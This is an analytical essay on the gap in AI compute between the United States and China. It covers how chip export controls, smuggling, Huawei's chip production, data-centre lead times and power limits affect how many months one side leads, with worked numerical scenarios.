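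Moonshot AI's models suggest faster growth in 2026. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token, or piece of text), according to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025), and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so training K2 took about 3×10²⁴ operations (calculated). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters for the successor, announced about a year later. Training K3 on the same amount of text would have taken 3.25 times as much compute, and matching growth of 4.8x would have required about 23 trillion tokens (both calculated). These models come from one company, so they are weak evidence of the trend for China as a whole.

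Growth at the frontier is also harder to measure than before. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x, which includes the earlier estimate of 4.8x. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, however, the compute used in the largest known run grew only about 3.9x a year (calculated). Grok 4 is still the largest run with a published estimate, but this doesn't show that growth has stopped, because Epoch AI has no compute figures for several later models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

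OpenAI's training runs did not grow steadily either. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale up the later stages of training and was under pressure to release a model. Epoch expected the next flagship model to reverse this decline. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

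The most direct update on the gap is from April 2026, when Epoch AI wrote that the difference in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown, "though not dramatically so". The ratio would have risen by almost 90% since January 2025 if the preferred trends had continued, and by about 30% under the alternative trends (both calculated). Epoch's description fits the smaller rise better but is too vague to rule out the larger one.

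### Training compute and total compute

A final training run can shrink while a company's total compute grows. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year of GPT-5's smaller run. Epoch AI found that final runs took up only a minority of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, as might be expected of a follower that can copy what works and run fewer experiments, but Z.ai did not. When a follower spends a larger share on final runs, the leader-to-follower ratio is smaller in training compute than in total research compute.

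Estimates of the gap in total compute vary too. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States as a whole has about nine times as much compute as China. In April, Epoch AI guessed with low confidence that the overall gap had not changed much over time, but it saw reasons for the gap to widen in the near term, chiefly the huge data centres being built in the United States.

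Compute spending by the leading American companies was still growing fast in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that it was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Compute grows faster than spending if a dollar buys more of it each year.

Comparing data centres gives a rough idea of how large a gap in training compute is now possible. Cottier estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, which probably makes it one of the largest in China. Colossus 2 is about 14 times as large. If developers used all of each site for training runs of the same length, the run at Colossus 2 would use about 14 times as much compute. That ratio is between the 10 and 23 that the two pairs of trends give for January 2027.

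Actual runs can be closer together than that. Cottier counts each Nvidia B200 or B300 as 2.5 H100s. If the chips that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra are worth the same, the run had at least 250,000 H100-equivalents, about three times Horinger's capacity (calculated). Cottier expects Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

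## Chip export controls: a one-time loss of chips or slower growth

Epoch AI found that Chinese training compute grew more slowly over a period that included US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. Whether these export controls cause a one-time loss of chips or a growing one matters more for the time lead than how many chips they keep out of China, which is what debates about them tend to focus on. A one-time loss adds a fixed number of months to the lead, while slower growth in the follower's chip supply lengthens the lead every year.

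Installed compute changes through purchases and retirements. Over one year,

growth factor = 1 + (purchases − retirements) ÷ stock at the start of the year

"Purchases" here covers every way of getting chips, including renting them, smuggling them and making them at home. To grow its stock 4x a year, a follower with 100,000 chips has to add 300,000 in the first year and 1.2 million in the second, plus replacements for any it retires, so its purchases also have to quadruple every year. At this pace, at least three-quarters of the chips it has at the end of any year were purchased that year (calculated). A control on new sales can therefore have a large effect within a year or two, even if the follower keeps every chip it already has.

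### Three effects on a ratio of eight

Suppose again that the leader has 800,000 chips, the follower has 100,000 and both grow 4x a year, so the lead is 18 months. If an export control removes half of the follower's chips once but doesn't change its growth rate, the ratio rises from 8 to 16. The backward lag and the catch-up time both rise by one doubling time, to 24 months, and stay there. Even a 90% loss would add only 20 months.

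Governments more often block a share of another country's new chips than take away chips it already has. Suppose the follower can get only half the chips it would otherwise have bought each year. It then has 250,000 chips after one year instead of 400,000, and 850,000 after two years instead of 1.6 million. The ratio climbs to 12.8, then to 15.1, and levels off at 16. In the long run, a permanent 50% cut in supply therefore sets the follower back no further than a single loss of half its stock, as long as the number of chips it tries to buy keeps quadrupling each year.

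If a control instead cuts the follower's growth from 4x to 3x a year, the catch-up time rises at once to about 23 months, while the backward lag is still 18 months. The backward lag then grows by about two and a half months a year. After three years, the compute ratio is 19, the backward lag is about 25.5 months and the catch-up time is about 32 months.

A fixed cap limits how many chips the follower can add each year. A cap of 300,000 has no effect in the first year, because the follower would have bought exactly that many anyway. By the third year, the follower has a million chips and the leader has 51.2 million. The lags in the table are all calculated, and are in months unless marked as years.

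| Control on the follower | Backward lag now | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Catch-up time after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Half the stock lost once | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Half of new purchases lost every year | 18 | 22 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Growth cut from 4x to 3x | 18 | 20.5 | 25.5 | 30.5 | 32 |
| Purchases capped at 300,000 a year | 18 | 18 | 34 | 54 | 167 years |

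The cap looks like the mildest control in the table after one year but is the harshest after three, so ranking the controls by their first-year effect on the ratio could put them in the wrong order.

A follower in that position would look for other suppliers or build its own factories, so the 167 years are not a forecast. They show that a follower adding a constant number of chips each year has almost no prospect of matching a level that the leader reached by compounding. Retirements tighten the cap further. If each chip lasts five years, a follower that buys 300,000 a year can never have more than 1.5 million in use. Once its stock stops growing, the backward lag grows by 12 months every year, the fastest it can grow unless the follower loses compute.

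### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the aim as keeping China from gathering very large amounts of computing power in one place. The rule limited each chip's performance but not the number of weaker chips China could buy. Nvidia designed slower versions for the Chinese market, the H800 and later the H20. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s.

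A fixed performance limit mainly slows growth, because the follower's chips stop improving while the leader's get better every year. In Dean's forecast, better chips account for part of the 2.25x annual growth in the world's AI compute. Without those improvements, the compute of a follower buying 1.65 times as many chips each year would grow only 1.65x a year (calculated). The follower could close that gap by buying many more chips, but it would also have to pay for the extra power and networking.

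The controls on chipmaking equipment limit China's own chip production. In 2023 the United States extended them to more types of machine and to 21 more countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The most important machines are for lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon. Without the most advanced lithography machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, gets fewer working chips from each batch. Blablová and Rahman give its reported yield as below 50%, compared with 90% for TSMC on comparable chips. The lower yield alone reduces China's output by a roughly constant share, about half.

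The equipment controls also slow growth, because they limit how small SMIC can make its transistors. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep about twice SMIC's transistor density through 2030, while Nvidia gains further from larger packages and from stacking chips in layers. Huawei can also put more silicon into each package, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and a package with more silicon wastes more good parts when it fails. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years for the rest of the decade.

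In December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which cut off China's main legal source of Nvidia chips. By then, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s. The United States lifted the restriction that July, but China then restricted H20 imports, which McGuire thinks was almost certainly a negotiating tactic.

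The United States has, however, loosened its controls on the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20. Since 15 January 2026, American officials have reviewed applications to sell it to China case by case, whereas before they refused them by default. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing by an independent American laboratory and a certificate that enough chips remain available in the United States. Exporters must also confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

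The supply condition ties exports to what American buyers need and sets no fixed number. A ceiling defined as a percentage of American sales would also take a share of supply, because it would rise with the leader's purchases. But a ceiling on a single model, such as the H200, would shrink once American buyers moved to newer chips.

McGuire considers a case where Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026. That would be about 9% of the compute Nvidia makes that year, but more than China could otherwise make in any year until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so the sale would roughly double the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated China could use at the end of 2025. At 4x annual growth, doubling China's compute shortens the lag by about six months (calculated). The gain would be one-time unless sales kept growing as fast as the leader's compute.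 McGuire assumes sales of 4.5 million H200s in 2027, which would be only 3% of Nvidia's output that year.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* reports that regulators have stalled H200 shipments, while Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion.

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls within the US Commerce Department, confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The requirement restricted what Chinese-owned companies could buy abroad, but a Malaysian data centre could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company.

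A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers this kind of rental. According to BIS (2026), its purpose is to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold equals about 760 H100s (calculated). It applies to one data centre or several linked ones, and also covers chips that a data centre first bought for other customers.

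Data centres that already rented out more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027 (calculated), to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. How much compute China loses will depend on how many licences BIS grants, since the rule is not a ban.

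The table matches each rule to the effect it most resembles.

| Date | Rule | Likely effect on Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on chips at or above the level of the A100 | Slower growth |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip limits and more controls on chipmaking equipment | A lost share of domestic output, and slower growth |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | A cap on domestic output once stockpiles run out |
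| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | One-time loss of a source of supply |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | One-time gain, if sales go ahead |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies | One-time loss of rented chips, and slower growth if rentals had been rising |

### China's supply in 2026

China gets compute from legal imports, its own factories, smuggling and foreign data centres. Legal imports have shrunk the most. Nvidia supplied 90% of China's AI compute before the controls, according to Blablová and Rahman. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source after the H20 restriction, at least by rated speed.

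| Source | Estimate in H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| H20 imports | 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| Huawei's production | 880,000 | 2026 |
| Smuggling | 480,000 (range 189,000 to 1.3 million) | 2025 |
| Foreign data centres | Just over 1 million available | End of 2025 |

The last row is ChinaTalk's estimate, and the others are from Epoch AI. The figures can't be added together because they cover different periods and the last one is a stock of chips, while the others are flows.

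Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the rated speed. At the high end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei reaches 6%. McGuire's estimates of Huawei's share are similar. In an aggressive case, which assumes double the production that public estimates support, the share falls from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, it starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027.

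These comparisons use rated speed, which probably overstates how well Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's. Huawei's software is much less mature, so more of its chips' capacity goes unused. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed to complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The gap is narrower for memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory and matters most when a finished model is generating answers. A company that mainly runs finished models for customers may therefore lose less than one that trains frontier models.

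Smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's median estimates. Part of the increase came from the tighter H20 rule, which gave buyers more reason to turn to smugglers. Indictments and press investigations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total, and the rest of the estimate is an allowance for undetected cases. Trade records also point to large flows. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

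The growth formula gives rough estimates for 2026. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that about 1.8 million H100-equivalents were in China at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese production at about 80%, so all Chinese factories together might add 1.1 million in 2026. If smugglers add another 480,000, China's domestic stock grows to about 1.9 times its size. Without smuggling it grows to 1.6 times, and with production, smuggling and three million H200s it grows to 3.5 times. Repeating that 3.5x growth in 2027 would take about 16 million more H100-equivalents (all calculated).

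The world's AI compute would grow about 2.7x in 2026 if it tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured (calculated). China's domestic stock is probably growing more slowly. If that stock grew at a sustained 1.9x a year, China's backward lag would lengthen by five to six months each year, using the world's past growth of 3x to 3.3x a year as a proxy for American growth (calculated). This estimate leaves out rented chips and chip retirements.

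After 2026, China's supply could look more like the fixed cap. Much of Huawei's current production depends on foreign memory. Of the 1.5 million chips it is likely to make in 2026, Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled parts. If Huawei relies only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than its total for 2026. Nvidia's output would rise from 23 million to nearly 100 million over the same period.

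Smuggled memory would raise Huawei's output but still leave it far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide. This would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible, and would raise Huawei's output to only 11% of Nvidia's.

### Moonshot and the loss of rented chips

China rents over a third of its compute abroad, by ChinaTalk's estimates. Losing all of it would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute by a factor of about 1.6. If compute grows 4x a year, this one-time loss would add about four months to China's lag. Small data centres could avoid the November 2026 rule, because each can still offer Chinese customers up to about 760 H100s' worth of compute without a licence. Replacing a million chips this way would take about 1,300 unlinked sites, none of them big enough for a large training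 run (all calculated).

Some companies would lose much more than the national average. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to increase from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

A longer interval between model releases increases a company's average lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before. If the frontier advances steadily, the lag grows by a month every month until the next release, so the average lag is the lag at release plus half the interval. For a company that is six months behind at each release, a six-month interval gives an average lag of nine months and a maximum of 12, while a 12-month interval gives an average of 12 and a maximum of 18 (calculated).

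This calculation assumes that each release now covers a full year of frontier progress, up from six months. A company that has just lost much of its compute may not manage that. If each Moonshot release improved only as much as before, the company would gain six months of progress every 12 months and its lag would grow by six months a year (calculated). Three months is therefore closer to the minimum effect. The reported expectation covers only the timing of releases, not the quality of the delayed models.

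### Anthropic's claim of a 12 to 24 month lead

In May 2026, before the rule on rented chips, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimated the current lead in frontier AI as at least several months and argued that stronger controls could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its favourable scenario, the United States stops smuggling and foreign rentals, tightens the equipment controls and prevents Chinese companies from using the outputs of American models to copy them. In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese models stay only a few months behind. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from limits on their compute.

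Anthropic gives the range without a calculation, but it cites a study in which stronger controls leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That ratio is worth 21 months at 4x growth and 24 months at 3.3x (calculated), both near the top of the range. But the capability lead has been much shorter than the compute lead, because Chinese companies also learn from American methods and models. Anthropic's range therefore depends on stopping that learning as well as on the chip controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

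The backward lag can grow by at most 12 months a year, even if Chinese AI stops advancing. For the lag to grow from about seven months in May 2026 to 12 months at the end of 2028, Chinese models would have to slow modestly, to 84% of the speed at which American ones covered the same ground. For it to reach 24 months, they would have to slow to 46% of that speed almost immediately (both percentages are calculated).

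Anthropic uses its range for both the backward lag and the catch-up time. In the favourable scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which is the backward lag. China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and that wait is the catch-up time. Anthropic also describes the lead as growing, in which case the catch-up time would be longer than the backward lag.

Stockpiling is one reason to expect the controls to have a delayed effect. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the controls on it took effect, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. According to McGuire, Huawei also illicitly obtained nearly three million AI chip dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. The United States gave buyers time to build up these supplies. According to RAND, officials took months to close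 gaps in the rules despite warnings, and chips for running finished models kept flowing to China in the meantime.

In the example with growth cut from 4x to 3x, a stockpile that lasts two years keeps the lag at 18 months until it runs out. The lag then reaches 25.5 months after five years instead of three, so each year of delay reduces the leader's lead at any later date by about two and a half months (calculated). Stockpiled machines keep making chips for years, unlike stockpiled memory, which can be used only once. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* reports that Chinese buyers imported $30.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, two-thirds of it from Japan and the Netherlands, and describes this as deliberate stockpiling. Anthropic wants the controls to cover servicing too, because the machines need spare parts and maintenance.

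Smuggling could delay the effect for longer than any stockpile, because smugglers can keep finding new supplies. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that the controls' success depends on preventing large-scale smuggling and keeping Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to American chips. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that technology for checking a chip's location could make smuggling negligible if the United States had the political will to require it.

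The other main objection is that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that blocking Nvidia pushes China to build a self-sufficient industry and costs American companies revenue they need for research. Nvidia put the cost of the H20 restriction at $5.5 billion. If ITIF is right, the controls raise the follower's future growth and lower the leader's. Epoch AI describes how the controls could improve Huawei's chips as a platform. Chinese developers who are pushed onto them expose faults in the software, which Huawei then fixes. This process is at an early stage, and Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

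Anthropic replies that China began its major chip programmes years before the controls. That weakens the claim that the controls caused the effort, but they may still have added to it. Anthropic also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's own chipmaking.

Even if the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, they could lengthen the lead for some years. Suppose a control halves the follower's stock but raises its growth from 4x to 5x a year. The follower then needs just over three years to catch up with where it would have been without the control. If growth rises only to 4.5x, it needs almost six (both calculated). The objection is therefore much stronger for someone who cares about the balance of power in 2035 than for someone who, like Anthropic, expects the decisive systems by 2028.

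Forecasts suggest that Huawei's output could grow faster at the end of the decade, though from a very low base. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. From about a million in 2028, that would be growth of 3.5x to 4.2x a year, compared with about 2.1x a year for Nvidia between 2026 and 2028. If Nvidia kept growing at 2.1x, Huawei would make only 3 to 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2030 (growth rates and percentages are calculated).

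## Epoch AI's forecast that longer building times will slow compute growth

Export controls slow only the follower's compute growth. Growth could also slow at the frontier, because the largest AI projects now need new data centres, power plants and chip factories, which take years to build. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho predicted such a slowdown in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an essay Epoch AI published in September 2025. Their best guess is that a project's lead time, from planning a new AI model to releasing it, grows by about a year with every tenfold increase in compute.

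The effect on the lead depends on whether the follower slows on the same date as the leader or only once it reaches the same size.

### Why bigger projects take longer

The returns on AI are too uncertain for investors to pay for an enormous compute expansion at once, even if they expect more compute to produce better AI. GATE, an economic model of AI, puts the best level of investment today at $25 trillion, but the essay calls this result dubious. Hardware for the second phase of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, cost nearly $10 billion, and a thousandfold expansion would probably cost at least a thousand times as much. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

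Epoch AI expects investors to expand perhaps tenfold at a time, checking the returns on each step before paying for the next. They can judge those returns only once the new compute is running and customers are using the models. Each step therefore takes at least as long as the lead time for new compute, which depends on what a company has to buy or build.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
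|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies rent out hundreds of chips at a few days' notice, while Meta's purchase of 10,000 A100s took six months. The Dutch company ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver the machines that factory upgrades depend on, and the factory then needs time to reach a good yield. The estimate for a new factory includes about three years of construction, as at TSMC's site in Arizona, plus permits and other preparation.

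In the essay, Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which it says had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer building times would delay it to around 2035. The later date implies average growth of about 1.5x a year in dollars. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that a dollar buys about 30% more AI compute each year, so growth in compute would fall from about 2.9x to 2x a year. A compute ratio of 8 would then be worth a lead of about 36 months instead of 24 (all calculated).

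Compute growth slows when lead times get longer, but not when they are long and constant, because a company can then order earlier. A company whose orders quadruple every year takes 20 months to order ten times as much. If the larger order also takes 12 months longer to arrive than the smaller one, the company's working compute takes 32 months to grow tenfold, so it grows 2.4x a year (calculated).

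By this arithmetic, OpenAI's trillion-dollar cluster would be less than two years late, arriving around 2032 (calculated). Epoch AI gets a delay of about five years because it adds up the delays from each step. That makes sense if investors wait for the results of each step before ordering the next, but not if they order in advance.

Epoch AI is unsure how fast lead times will grow. It writes that a tenfold increase might add only four months to lead times instead of eight, although its main estimate elsewhere in the essay is about a year. For a company whose orders quadruple every year, adding four months would reduce annual growth to 3.2x, and adding eight would reduce it to 2.7x (calculated).

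### Training compute can keep growing for longer

The forecast is mainly about a company's total compute. Epoch AI thought training compute could still grow 5x a year for one or two years, because developers could use a larger share of their chips for training. If installed compute grows 2.2x a year, that share would have to grow 2.3x a year to sustain this. A company that starts by using 20% of its compute for its largest training run would need 45% after one year and slightly more than 100% after two (calculated).

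Developers can also train for longer on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the 4.8x annual growth in frontier training compute since 2020 to longer runs. If runs kept lengthening at the same rate, they would last a full year by around 2029. Epoch AI considers runs much longer than that unlikely, and competition between products may keep runs shorter.

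If every run had lasted one year, training compute would have grown 3.2x a year. A ratio of 8 in training compute is worth a lead of 16 months at 4.8x annual growth and 21 months at 3.2x (calculated). But developers don't all reach the limit on run length at the same time. A follower whose runs last four months could still triple its training compute by extending them to a year, after the leader can no longer extend its own.

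### When both sides slow on the same date

Suppose the leader has 800,000 chips and the follower 100,000 on the day growth falls from 4x to 2x a year for both. The ratio stays at 8, but the two lags change at different times. All figures in the table are calculated.

| Months before or after the slowdown | Compute ratio | Backward lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 before | 8 | 18 months | 18 months |
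| 12 before | 8 | 18 months | 24 months |
| 6 before | 8 | 18 months | 30 months |
| Day of the slowdown | 8 | 18 months | 36 months |
| 12 after | 8 | 24 months | 36 months |
| 24 after | 8 | 30 months | 36 months |
| 36 after | 8 | 36 months | 36 months |

Catch-up time starts to rise 18 months before the slowdown, because from then on the follower can't complete all three doublings it needs before growth slows. With a year left, it can complete two doublings at six months each, but the third takes 12 months, so its catch-up time is 24 months.

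The backward lag starts to rise only when growth slows, and catch-up time has already doubled by then. A year after the slowdown begins, the follower has 200,000 chips, as many as the leader had a year before it began, so the lag is 24 months. The lag keeps growing by six months a year until 36 months after the slowdown begins, then stops growing because it covers only years of slow growth.

Longer building times would probably slow growth more gradually. If the growth rate fell evenly from 4x to 2x over three years, catch-up time would be 21 months at the start of the decline. The backward lag would be only 26 months at the end and would take three more years to reach 36 months (all calculated).

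### When each side slows at the same size

Suppose growth falls from 4x to 2x a year for any company that reaches 800,000 chips. The leader slows today, but the follower keeps growing 4x a year for another 18 months. These figures are also calculated.

| Months after the leader slows | Leader's chips | Follower's chips | Compute ratio | Backward lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800,000 | 100,000 | 8 | 18 months |
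| 6 | 1.13 million | 200,000 | 5.7 | 18 months |
| 12 | 1.6 million | 400,000 | 4 | 18 months |
| 18 | 2.26 million | 800,000 | 2.8 | 18 months |
| 36 | 6.4 million | 2.26 million | 2.8 | 18 months |

The catch-up time also stays at 18 months, because the follower repeats the leader's history. The falling ratio therefore doesn't mean that the follower is catching up.

Epoch AI's lead times mostly work this way, because they depend on how much a company invests. A follower building its first $3 billion data centre faces the same delay of one to two years that the leader faced. By themselves, such delays reduce the compute ratio but don't change the lead in months.

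If the follower never meets the limit, it overtakes the leader. With the leader growing 2x a year and the follower 4x, the follower closes a compute ratio of 8 in 36 months. The backward lag stays constant for the first 18 months, because the follower is still passing through compute levels that the leader passed while growing 4x a year. The lag then shrinks by one month per month until the two are level (calculated).

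### Limits on chips and capital

A shortage of advanced chips affects most buyers at the same time. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit. American developers all depend on the same few suppliers for these. Huawei already faces separate limits because of export controls, so a shortage at TSMC could slow only American companies.

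A worldwide limit on chip output may slow the largest American AI companies before it slows smaller ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would reach about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the total. A developer with 1% of the world's compute could keep outgrowing the total for much longer.

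Once the leading developers have used up the spare supply, compute growth of 4x a year would require capital spending on AI to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If spending stayed flat, the stock of compute would still grow for years, but by a smaller percentage each year, so a fixed compute ratio would be worth an increasingly long time lead.

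A fall in capital markets would also happen at a particular time, but it might slow only American compute growth. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips.

Money may not be the main constraint in the United States. The Information argues that it is, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Lenders agreed partly because Google and Broadcom, which profit from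 the expansion, promised to cover some of the losses if payments stopped.

Lenders committed $34.5 billion for Anthropic's chips before much of the revenue existed, which is evidence against the assumption that investors wait for the results of each step. However, they release the money in about 16 stages as the hardware arrives. Anthropic shortened its lead time by using five sites at once, from developers that already had land, permits and power connections. The essay had suggested starting on permits before the funding was in place.

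### Limits on power and permits

The power available at a single site limits the size of a training run. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, estimated in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) that the largest runs used 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025 and would need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. Developers can partly avoid this limit by spreading a run over several sites, and according to EPRI they have already synchronised data centres 15 to 50 miles apart.

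Chinese developers will probably meet the problems of very large sites later than American ones. The largest Chinese site in a June 2026 list by Epoch AI, Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, reached 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. Colossus had passed that size 11 months earlier (calculated). American companies are much closer together in timing. The list shows four sites reaching about a million H100-equivalents between July and November 2026, including one each for SpaceXAI, Meta and OpenAI. A limit at that size would slow the leading American developers at almost the same time.

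A national power shortage affects all of a country's developers. EPRI estimated that AI data centres in the United States had 5 gigawatts of capacity in August 2025 and could have more than 50 by 2030, growth of about 1.6x a year. If each gigawatt also supported a third more compute every year, as happened at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, American compute would grow about 2.1x a year. A compute ratio of 8 would then be worth a lead of 34 months (calculated). Capacity could exceed EPRI's forecast, but faster growth would need still more power.

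China has more room to expand its power supply. It has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, and Ostrovsky quotes the historian Chris Miller as saying that energy is the input to AI in which the United States is least competitive. For now, China lacks the chips to use most of this advantage. At OpenAI's average of about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025 would need only about 2 gigawatts (calculated), though less efficient chips would need more.

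China's power supply would matter more if China could get many more chips. If the United States had 8 times China's compute and grew 2x a year while China grew 4x, China would catch up in three years. But China's domestic stock is probably growing only about 1.9x a year. If that pace continued while American growth fell to 2x, the ratio would barely change. The backward lag would still lengthen to about three years, because Chinese compute would grow slowly through levels the United States had passed quickly (all calculated).

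### Growth up to December 2026

Large data centres have taken less time than the essay expected. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. The essay cited a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, a Meta data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts. The June 2026 list puts Hyperion at 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, enough to make it the world's largest.

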